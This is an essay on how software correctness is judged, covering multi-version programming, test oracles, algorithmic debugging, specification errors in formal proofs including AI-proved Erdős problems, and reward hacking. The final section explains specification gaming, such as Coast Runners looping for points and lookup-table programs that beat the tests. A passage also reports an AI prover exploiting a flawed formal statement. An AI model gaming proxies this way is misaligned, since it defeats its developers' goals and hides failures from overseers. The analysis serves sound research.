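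The two faulty leap-year rules are never wrong about the same year. "Divisible by 4" is wrong only for century years that aren't divisible by 400, such as 1900, and "divisible by 4 but not by 100" is wrong only for multiples of 400, such as 2000. Comparing the two programs therefore exposes every error in both. If two programmers both wrote "divisible by 4", their programs would agree about every year, and comparing them would reveal no errors.

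The value of a second version thus depends on whether its author makes different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, using 15 conditions about the positions of points. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

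Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they called the gold program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

If version i fails with probability pᵢ and the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The probability that exactly one fails is

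P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

and the probability that more than one fails is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The real number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Some pairs of programs were much more alike than that average suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. Independent programs with those failure rates would, on average, fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on.

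About half of the 45 faults in the programs occurred in more than one of them. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Alternatively, testing may remove the faults that only one person makes. One version failed on only 231 inputs because it missed the 180-degree case, and a fault that rare has less than a 5% chance of showing up in 200 random tests.

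The experiment undermines the calculation that multiplies small failure rates together to get an extremely small one, but comparing versions can still expose failures. On about 92% of the inputs where any program failed, only one program failed, so a comparison would have exposed the failure. Knight and Leveson also counted a joint failure whenever two programs each got any of their 241 results wrong, even if they got different results wrong, and a comparison would catch some of those cases too. The students' programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and they all solved the same problem.

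Comparing versions also can't reveal an error in the specification they share. Knight and Leveson used a specification that earlier researchers had already used and corrected. If it had stated that "Miss" is the title of a child, all 27 programmers could have followed it and their programs would have agreed. Other researchers tried to avoid this by using three specifications in different languages, but the same person wrote all three.

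Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, and according to The Shape of Code, people have begun to experiment with such versions again. Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, because they all come from the same training.

### Who knows the right answer

When two versions disagreed, Knight and Leveson relied on the gold program to decide which was right. It had already run on several million tests in an earlier study. They acknowledged that all 28 programs could share a fault, though they thought this very unlikely.

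A *test oracle* is any means of determining the right output for a given input. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people who write about testing usually assume an oracle exists, but many programs have none, or have one that would take an extraordinary amount of time to consult. People often write a program because they don't know the answer. Other programs produce more output than anyone could check.

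In Weyuker's accounting example, a program adds up the assets of a large company. An accountant can reject a total of a few hundred dollars without knowing the correct one. But if a wrong total is about the expected size, the accountant would have to redo the whole calculation to detect the error. Similarly, the pilots at Birmingham would surely have rejected a load sheet that was 20 tonnes too light, but 1.6 tonnes looked like an ordinary difference.

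Weyuker also includes programs whose tester has a misconception. In effect there are then two specifications, the original one and the one in the tester's head. Suppose a programmer believes that every fourth year is a leap year and writes both the function and its tests:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(1900) == True
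```

All three tests pass. The last one uses the kind of year that would expose the error, but its expected answer is wrong too. If B is the function the programmer believes is correct, the code computes B and every test compares B(x) with B(x), so more tests won't help.

An author's own tests are much better at catching slips. If the same programmer typed `year % 4 == 1` by accident, the code would no longer match the belief, and the test for 2024 would fail. Whether a test can find an error depends on where its expected answer comes from. A test for 1900 would have exposed the misconception if its expected answer had come from a printed calendar or a colleague who knew about century years. Asking a second person with the same misconception would not help, just as writing a second version of the program does not help if it contains the same mistake.

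### Questions about one wrong result

A tester has to supply an answer for every input in advance, but judging whether a result is right is often easier. In 1982 Ehud Shapiro used this in a method called *algorithmic debugging*, which starts when a person notices a wrong result.

Here is the museum's code with one wrong condition, `<=` where the museum's rule needs `<`:

```python
def is_child(age):
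    return age <= 12

def fee(age):
    if is_child(age):
        return 0
    return 10

def bill(ages):
    total = 0
    for age in ages:
        total = total + fee(age)
    return total
```

A family aged 40, 12 and 7 comes to the desk. The program charges them 10 pounds, and the cashier expected 20. The debugger repeats the calculation and records every call with its result, placing each one beneath the call that used it:

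```
bill([40, 12, 7]) = 10
    fee(40) = 10
        is_child(40) = False
    fee(12) = 0
        is_child(12) = True
    fee(7) = 0
        is_child(7) = True
```

The cashier has already said that the top line is wrong. The debugger now asks about the lines beneath it:

| Is this result right? | Cashier's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| `fee(40) = 10` | Yes | The debugger ignores this line and the one beneath it |
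| `fee(12) = 0` | No | The search continues beneath this line |
| `is_child(12) = True` | No | Nothing lies beneath this line, so the fault is in `is_child` |

The cashier never has to read the code. The debugger looks for a call that produced a wrong result from right ones, because a call that received a wrong result may have handled it correctly. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) calls the node for such a call a "buggy node". A tree with a wrong result at the top always contains one. The debugger can find one by starting at the top and moving down to a wrong result for as long as there is one beneath. Because the tree is finite, this must end at a wrong result with only right results, or none, beneath it.

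In larger trees, the order of the questions matters. Shapiro proposed a strategy called divide-and-query, in which each question is about a result that splits the remaining tree roughly in half.

The answers come from what Caballero and colleagues call the intended interpretation, the set of all possible computations with their expected results. The program doesn't contain it, so a person has to supply it, and two people may supply different ones. Suppose another cashier thinks a 12-year-old is a child but still has to pay. This cashier answers "yes" to the last question. Then `fee(12) = 0` is a wrong result computed from a right one, and the debugger locates the error in `fee` instead of `is_child`. Both conclusions are sound, because where the error lies depends on what the functions are supposed to mean. The first cashier wants a different definition of a child, and the second wants a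 fee that doesn't depend on whether the customer is a child.

Shapiro worked with Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical rules. *The Prolog Debugger and Declarative Programming. Examples* (2020) traces an error in a program that sorts a list by inserting its numbers one at a time. To insert 1 into the list [3], the program first inserts 1 into an empty list and correctly gets [1]. It then uses that result to produce [3, 1], which is wrong. The fault must therefore be in the rule that connects the two steps.

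The method can also find a missing condition. Caballero and colleagues present a sorting program that splits a list into numbers up to a chosen value and numbers above it. The rule for the upper group doesn't check that a number is larger than the chosen value, so any number can end up there. Given [2, 1], the program can put 1 among the numbers above 2 and return [2, 1] as the sorted list. A coverage tool would find no untested line, but a person asked whether 1 is above 2 will say no, and the method can use that answer to find the incomplete rule.

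In *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a textbook's version of the method, the person only has to answer true or false. Many debuggers also accept "don't know", which is useful when a result is too complicated to judge, and "inadmissible", which means that the call should never have happened with that input. "Inadmissible" is probably the best answer to `is_weekend(9) = True`. It lets a person report that the intention doesn't cover an input, without making up an opinion about it.

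Caballero and colleagues observe that algorithmic debugging has still not moved from universities to industry. Recording every call takes time and memory, and debugging a large program can require answering many questions. The method also can't start until someone sees a wrong result, which won't happen if no 12-year-old visits the museum or the cashier doesn't notice the missing 10 pounds.

### Questions chosen to separate candidate programs

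A tool can also ask the author what they meant before anything has gone wrong. This matters more now that people ask language models for code, because a short request may fit several programs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that occurred more than once. Lahiri argues that only the user can settle such a choice, so a tool should direct the user's attention to inputs for which the possible programs give different results.

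TiCoder, a system that *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, works this way. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests from the user's request. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly. For a test t that G⁺ candidates pass and G⁻ candidates fail, the score is

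s(t) = min(G⁺, G⁻) / max(G⁺, G⁻)

Suppose a user asks for a leap-year function and the model writes three candidates: "divisible by 4", "divisible by 4 but not by 100", and the Gregorian rule.

| Test | Candidates that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `is_leap(2024) == True` | All three | 0 |
| `is_leap(1900) == True` | "Divisible by 4" | 1/2 |
| `is_leap(2000) == True` | "Divisible by 4" and the Gregorian rule | 1/2 |

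The test for 2024 would not distinguish between the three rules. If the user rejects the test for 1900, TiCoder removes "divisible by 4". If the user then accepts the test for 2000, TiCoder removes "divisible by 4 but not by 100", which leaves the Gregorian rule. The accepted test can also be used to check later versions of the function.

TiCoder also compares versions of a program, but a person settles the disagreements. Shared mistakes cause the same problem here. If the model wrote only programs that compute "divisible by 4", every test would score 0 and TiCoder would have no reason to prefer a question about 1900 to any other. If the candidates disagreed about 1900, a user who believes that every fourth year is a leap year would answer that question wrongly, and TiCoder would remove the two candidates that handle 1900 correctly.

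Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method on 15 people. Each participant did three small programming tasks, each with a different assistant. Each task had five programs, one correct and four faulty, and the participant had to say which one, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five programs. Another first showed two tests to accept or reject and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed only the test inputs and asked for the outputs.

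| Assistant | Correct judgements | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Asks whether tests are right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Asks for the outputs | 64% | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not, and neither were the differences in time. The percentages are probably estimates from the study's statistical model, since 84% of 15 answers isn't a whole number. Lahiri repeats the rise to 84% and describes the participants as 15 professional developers, but the original study lists six from industry and nine from academia.

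Some of the improvement comes from having fewer programs to choose from, rather than from a better grasp of what the program should do. A participant who judged the tests correctly had three or four programs left instead of five, so a pure guess would have been right 25–33% of the time instead of 20%. The participants were also working from the researchers' intention, which was written down and would be explained on request. People with only a partly formed intention of their own might find the questions harder, or more useful, because a question can show them a case they hadn't considered.

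Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two collections of short programming problems, using a reference program to answer in place of the user. On one collection, GPT-4-32k solved 67% of the problems by itself, 82% after one yes/no answer and 84% after five. The simulated user never made a mistake, so Fakhoury and colleagues treat these gains as an upper limit. The models are also old, and newer ones write fewer wrong programs.

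Real users made mistakes. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When participants saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the answer 0, all of them correctly accepted it. When they had to supply the answer themselves, half gave 3, the first gap inside the list. Given the answer 3, TiCoder removes the correct program, and the participant's best option is then to reject all the remaining programs.

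## What a proof of correctness does and does not show

The participants in TiCoder's trial judged a program one input at a time, while a proof can cover every input at once. For example, a programmer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year can write that belief down as a specification and prove in one line that `year % 4 == 0` meets it for every year. The proof is valid, but the program still wrongly calls 1900 a leap year.

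People write such proofs in formal languages like Lean and Rocq. Each comes with a proof checker, a fairly small program that rejects a proof if any step breaks the rules of logic.

### The Moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat decided not to believe the report. International tensions were fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The alarm came from radar signals reflecting off the rising Moon, which the designers had not foreseen. An attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

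In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that proving the warning system correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

Smith argued that every program depends on a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world it deals with. A model has to leave things out, or nobody could calculate with it. Many traffic lights, for example, use buried metal detectors to detect waiting traffic, which works for cars but often not for bicycles, because they contain too little iron. Programmers write both the specification and the program in terms of the model, and a proof shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. If the model leaves out the Moon, so do the specification and the program, and the proof still succeeds. In Michael Jackson's terms, the proof connects the code to the specification S, while the mistake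 at Thule was in E, the assumptions about the environment.

Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call the result "relative consistency", because a proof shows only that two descriptions, the specification and the program, are compatible. If an attempted proof fails, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. Smith observed that people almost always have to adjust both to make them agree.

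Smith's example is a program that is meant to split a number into two factors, like the one in the Marginalia essay. Someone proves that it meets its specification, then tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. If the author changes the specification to rule out 1, it still allows −1 and −14.

Smith also asked whose intention a correct program should match. Suppose the people want peace. The President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for systems that monitor radar, a computer company has to respond to six radar patterns, and engineers have to build amplifiers. Finally, a technician writes a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. A proof is most feasible for the technician's program because its intention is the easiest to write down, but that intention is also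 the furthest from what the people wanted.

A simulation would not have revealed the problem with the Moon either, because it would have been based on the same model. Smith thought the best evidence for a program was a long record of use in its real setting, where some failures could be tolerated. The missile defence system the United States was then planning could never have such a record.

### Ladkin's reply

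Smith asked whether we could sleep more easily if somebody proved all such systems correct, and Ladkin replied in *Limiting Program Verification*, "I sure would." Ladkin agreed that a proof covers only the relation between a program and its specification, and that the requirements are the weak point. But he thought Smith was wrong to conclude that nobody can prove that a system does what people intend.

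Ladkin's main objection is that not every specification depends on a model in Smith's sense. A model aeroplane in a wind tunnel stands in for the real one but differs from it in size, weight and material, so a conclusion about the model may not hold for the real aeroplane. A description is about the thing itself, and it can leave out details and still be true. "My jacket is red" is true even though it leaves out the jacket's size and pockets. Similarly, the specification of a program for the greatest common divisor can state what a greatest common divisor is. A proof that the program meets this specification then shows that it does what its users want, as long as the hardware works.

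A specification can allow for hardware failure. If P is the condition the system must satisfy, the specification becomes "either the hardware has failed or P". If P is false despite the proof, the hardware has failed, and the owner needs an engineer to change a circuit board because the programmers can't help. A specification can allow for human operators in a similar way, by stating what the system will do if they follow their instructions. Ladkin knew of no similar way to allow for a mistake in the requirements.

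Ladkin also adapted an argument that the philosopher George Berkeley used against John Locke. If we knew the world only through models, we would have nothing to compare a model with, and could never tell whether it was a good one. Smith thinks we can sometimes tell, so Ladkin concluded that we must have more direct knowledge of the world, which we could put straight into the specification.

This is a good argument against the claim that models always stand in the way, but it would not have helped at Thule. The designers knew about the Moon but didn't think of it when they designed the system, and a direct description can leave something out as easily as a model can. Ladkin grants that it may be impossible to establish precisely that a missile-warning system does what its users intend, and that mistakes in mathematical requirements can be hard to detect, as Smith's factoring program shows.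 So Smith and Ladkin mostly disagree about how many systems have requirements simple enough to state in full.

### What a proof rules out

Where the requirements are clear, proofs can work very well. According to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a common tool for compressing data, and proved it in Lean. A tester then used Claude heavily to try to break it. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the result that the proved code had no memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, in 105 million runs. The tester found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need.

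Trying to write a proof can also reveal errors before the proof is finished. Smith noticed this in 1985, pointing out that proofs force people to spell out their model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a recent case in which the head of Anthropic's coding tool had a language model restate a software package in Lean and got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, consider the bugs real but don't think such a run answers the question "is this code correct?"

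How much a proof attempt finds depends on who supplies the rule that the code should follow. Anthropic tested this on 21 old bugs from four open-source projects, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports. Claude Mythos 5 read the faulty code and had to produce an input on which it behaved differently from the repaired version. In some trials the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey, and in others it had to work out the rule from the code:

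| Method | Bugs found when the model inferred the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing (trying many generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |

Some of the improvement must come from the hint. The researchers supplied the rule that each bug was known to break, so the model knew where to look, and nobody has such a rule for an undiscovered bug. The blind results may also be too high, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed by 2024 without seeing any code. Even so, the proofs did worse than code review without the rule and slightly better with it, as we would expect of a method that can only compare code with a stated rule.

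### Specifications that allow too much

Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He thinks AI widens it because models write code faster than people can review it, and the code looks right even when it isn't. Lahiri proposes having models write formal specifications as well, but these can be wrong too.

For example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. Written out in words, it has two parts:

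- If an element is in the result, it is in both lists.
- No element appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Every correct answer satisfies both parts. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, because an empty list has no elements that could violate either part. A proof that this program meets the specification would be valid. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the first part fixes this by also requiring the result to include every element that appears in both lists.

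A specification is *sound* if it never rejects a right answer, and *complete* if it rejects every wrong one. Lahiri measures both with a set of tests T, each of which is an input i with its right output o. Write S(i, o) for "the specification S allows the output o for the input i". Then S is sound for T if S(i, o) is true for every test in T. To measure completeness, the researcher alters each right output and counts how often the specification notices:

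completeness = (altered outputs that S rejects) / (all altered outputs)

Suppose that the input is the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so the right output is [2, 3]. Here are five ways to alter it:

| Altered output | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Allows | Rejects |
| [ ] | Allows | Rejects |
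| [3, 2] | Allows | Allows |

The original specification scores 2/5 and the repaired one 4/5. The last row may not show a fault, because the user may not care about the order. For this reason, Lahiri uses a fraction instead of requiring a specification to reject every altered output.

Soundness and completeness catch opposite mistakes. The refrigerator specification that is true of everything is sound for any tests, but its completeness is 0. The specification derived from the museum's faulty code fixes the fee for every age, so it would reject any altered fee, but it wrongly requires free entry for 12-year-olds. It would appear sound in tests at ages 7 and 40, and only a test at age 12 would show that it isn't.

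Lahiri acknowledges that collecting enough tests is hard, and that the altered outputs have to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make. In the study he describes, the method still improved on human judgement by finding three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

Soundness also depends on what the user wants. If a user wants repeats to count, so that the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2], then even the repaired specification is unsound for that user, because it rejects the right answer.

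The request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] is ambiguous. A typical model writes a program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. For a user who wants [1, 3, 4], Lahiri offers a specification that requires every element of the result to occur exactly once in the original list, and every element that occurs exactly once in the original list to be in the result. This excludes [1, 2, 3, 4] because 2 occurs twice in the original.

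But Lahiri's specification is itself too weak. The list [1, 1, 3, 4] satisfies both parts because neither limits how often an element may appear in the result. A program that adds a duplicate instead of removing duplicates could therefore be proved to meet the specification. Testing the specification against an altered output with a repeated element would have exposed this.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

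Writing the proof used to be the part of verification that took the most work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, and chose the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing. Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length in its title.

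The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass generated data to a library and check for crashes. Fuzzing can try millions of inputs, but not all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input under 64 MB and show that the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

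Claude wrote the specifications as well as the proofs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements, and Rocq then checked the proofs of those statements. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why years of fuzzing had missed it.

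The division of labour matters because Rocq can't detect a bad specification. "Formally verified" covers only what Claude's statements express, and if a fuzz test were turned into the wrong statement, the proof would still be valid. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that nobody needs to trust an AI that writes proofs, because the checker will reject the bad ones. This is a strong argument, although checkers can have bugs too, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed for Lean. But it applies only to the proofs, and someone still has to read the specifications.

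"Does not crash" is an unusually safe specification because almost every library author wants it. This is probably why one team could cover 123 libraries without asking their authors what they meant. But it is also weak, since an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would meet it unless an assertion in the fuzz test caught the error.

The proofs also depend on a model of the operating system Linux. They are about compiled code for RISC-V, a type of processor, so they don't rely on the compiler, though they cover only programs that do one thing at a time. If real Linux differs from the model in a relevant way, the guarantee may fail, much as it did with Jackson's heavy lift car.

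Other projects have had similar gains in speed. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for under 500 dollars, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months. The article also quotes June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warning that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications too.

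FlashProve is Anthropic's prototype for letting a customer check which language model produced a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and its developers don't promise that all three match. They proved that a slow checking program in Lean accepts only what their theorem covers. A fast C++ version gave the same result on every test they ran, which is evidence, but not proof, that the two agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check that they match the paper.

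### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Formal statements of problems are sometimes wrong even in mathematics, where it should be easiest to say exactly what one means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when typing it into Lean, 2 would be a counterexample, and Lean would accept the disproof.

Something like this happened with a problem posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 by exploiting an error in its formal statement.

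Problem 124 is a subtler case. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive, records how the mismatch came to light. On 30 November 2025, one user announced that Aristotle had proved the problem by itself. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that the proof was very short and that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems, answered less than three hours later.

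Bloom had compared the statement with Erdős's publications and found two versions of the question. The original, in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, was harder, and Aristotle's proof didn't appear to address it. Aristotle had solved an easier version that Erdős published alone in two 1997 problem collections. According to an account quoted on Hacker News, Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of the three papers, and nobody noticed until Aristotle solved the problem.

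So the Lean statement matched a question Erdős had written down. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder question and miswritten it, but called this speculation. The evidence is mixed, since the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, but its authors may have overlooked it.

The proof itself contained no sign of this. People became suspicious because a problem that had been open for about 30 years had a very short solution, and Bloom could then check the sources. An AI system may miss such a warning sign. Another thread in the Zulip Chat Archive concerns a project to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. An AI tool had proved a lemma (a minor result for use in a larger proof) whose statement was wrong. A participant approved a repair that corrected the statement and deleted the proof, and remarked that such tools may not "notice" when a lemma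 is suspiciously easy.

The same participant thought the team would have found the error anyway, because the faulty lemma would not have worked when someone tried to use it. In a large proof, each lemma has to fit the steps that depend on it, so a wrong one tends to cause problems there. But nothing in the project depends on the final theorem, so a person has to check its statement.

A statement can also be wrong without anyone having made a mistake, because the original wording has several meanings. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which can reasonably be read in three ways. The exact density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. For some sets this share never settles on one value, so mathematicians also define an upper density, the highest level the share keeps returning to, and a lower density, the lowest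 such level. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

That system worked on 353 formal statements and settled nine, which belonged to seven problems. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, it resolved only four of the seven unambiguously. For two of the others, it settled some parts or a variant, but the main problem remains open.

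For their own set of 68 open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator. It accepts a proof only if the theorem is identical to their trusted statement and every definition behind the statement is unchanged. An AI system therefore can't get credit for proving something similar or for redefining a term. The trusted statement still has to represent the original problem correctly. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their statements from a public library and generated the other 18 with software, and Bloom read each of those 18 to check it against the original problem.

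Erdős died in 1996, so Bloom could not ask him what he meant. When Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one that seemed closest to the "spirit" of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

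## Reward functions, tests and training data as stand-ins for a goal

Before Adamczewski and Bloom could score an AI system, someone had to decide what would count as solving an Erdős problem. People who train AI systems face the same decision on a larger scale. A system may make millions of attempts at its tasks, and nobody can read them all, so trainers use a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for the goal, such as a suite of tests. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the proxy is a reward function. *Specification gaming*, which most of the research literature calls reward hacking, means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that defeats its author's purpose.

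### The category "success"

A test suite is a program that sorts other programs into successes and failures. Here is a small one for leap-year functions:

```python
def passes(f):
    return f(2024) == True and f(2023) == False
```

Its author wants to accept exactly the functions that follow the Gregorian rule, but the code accepts any function that gives these two answers:

| Candidate function | Verdict of the tests | Verdict the author wanted |
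|---|---|---|
| Gregorian rule | Pass | Pass |
| "Divisible by 4" | Pass | Fail |
| `year == 2024` | Pass | Fail |
| Always True | Fail | Fail |

The second and third functions belong to the disagreement set, along with infinitely many others. Both tests are right, and the suite is wrong only because it is incomplete. If the author adds the mistaken test `f(1900) == True`, the suite also rejects the Gregorian rule, so the disagreement set now contains the correct function.

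*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check) divides the answers that a checker accepts into correct ones and wrong ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) writes p for the share of a model's answers that the checker accepts, so that

p = p_G + p_H

where p_G is the share that are accepted and correct, and p_H the share that are accepted and wrong. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for any other, the average reward is p. Suppose that 50% of a model's answers are correct and another 10% are wrong but accepted. If training changes these shares to 35% and 25%, the average reward stays at 60%, and the developers see no change.

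### Searching through many candidates

A gap in a test suite matters more when a computer is searching for programs that pass. Suppose that a share d of the programs a model writes for some task fall in the disagreement set, because they pass the tests but are wrong. One program lands there with probability d. The chance that n independent programs all avoid the set is (1 − d)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. For d = 0.75%, which is also the share of years that the rule "divisible by 4" gets wrong, this gives:

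| Programs tried | Chance that at least one passes but is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 7.3% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% |

The formula assumes that every program has the same chance of landing in the set and that the programs are independent. Programs from one model probably aren't independent, since even Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes while working separately. If a model wrote the same program every time, the chance would stay at 0.75% however often it tried.

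A wrong program that passes the tests won't necessarily be the one a developer uses. Suppose a share d of the programs are wrong but pass, a share g are correct and pass, and the developer keeps the first program that passes. The chance that this program is wrong is d/(d + g), which doesn't depend on the number of programs, n. With d at 0.75%, the chance is 2.4% if g is 30%, and 75% on a hard task where g might be 0.25%. If no correct program can pass the tests, it is 100%.

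A score that is higher for wrong programs than for correct ones is more dangerous. Suppose the reward also counts speed, and a program that looks up the expected answers runs faster than any that calculates them. A developer who generates 1,000 programs and keeps the highest-scoring one will then get a lookup table 99.95% of the time.

Training makes this even worse, because it changes the model between rounds, so d doesn't stay fixed. As a toy example, suppose each round doubles the odds of a lookup table relative to everything else. If its share starts at 0.75%, it reaches 49% after seven rounds and 89% after ten.

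A score that usually favours correct answers can still fail if people search long enough. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This works only if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. When the scores follow bell curves and those of wrong answers vary a lot, generating more answers can make the result worse.

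For example, suppose half of the answers are correct, and their scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Above a score of 3, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one, but above 6, wrong answers outnumber correct ones by more than forty to one. The highest-scoring of five answers will usually be correct, but the highest-scoring of five thousand will nearly always be wrong.

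### When a higher score means a worse result

The standard early example is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), about an AI agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners. DeepMind (2020) explains that the intended goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent also got a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The policy that earned the most reward was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

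Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of such cases. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Take two reward functions, the true one with value J₁ and the proxy with value J₂. They are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

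J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The true reward ranks π′ higher and the proxy ranks π higher. Pairs of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order form another disagreement set.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. One proxy gives a point for the attic only, and another gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom:

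| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy for the attic | Proxy for the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Raising the proxy reward then never lowers the true reward, but the robot can still earn the full proxy reward without cleaning the kitchen.

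That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. For example, a robot might always clean the kitchen, clean the bedroom nine times out of ten and never clean the attic. On average, its true reward is 1.9 and its proxy reward is 0.9. A robot that cleans only the attic has a true reward and a proxy reward of 1, so the worse robot gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them assigns every policy the same value. A reward for a narrow task is therefore hackable relative to a reward that covers everything its author cares about.

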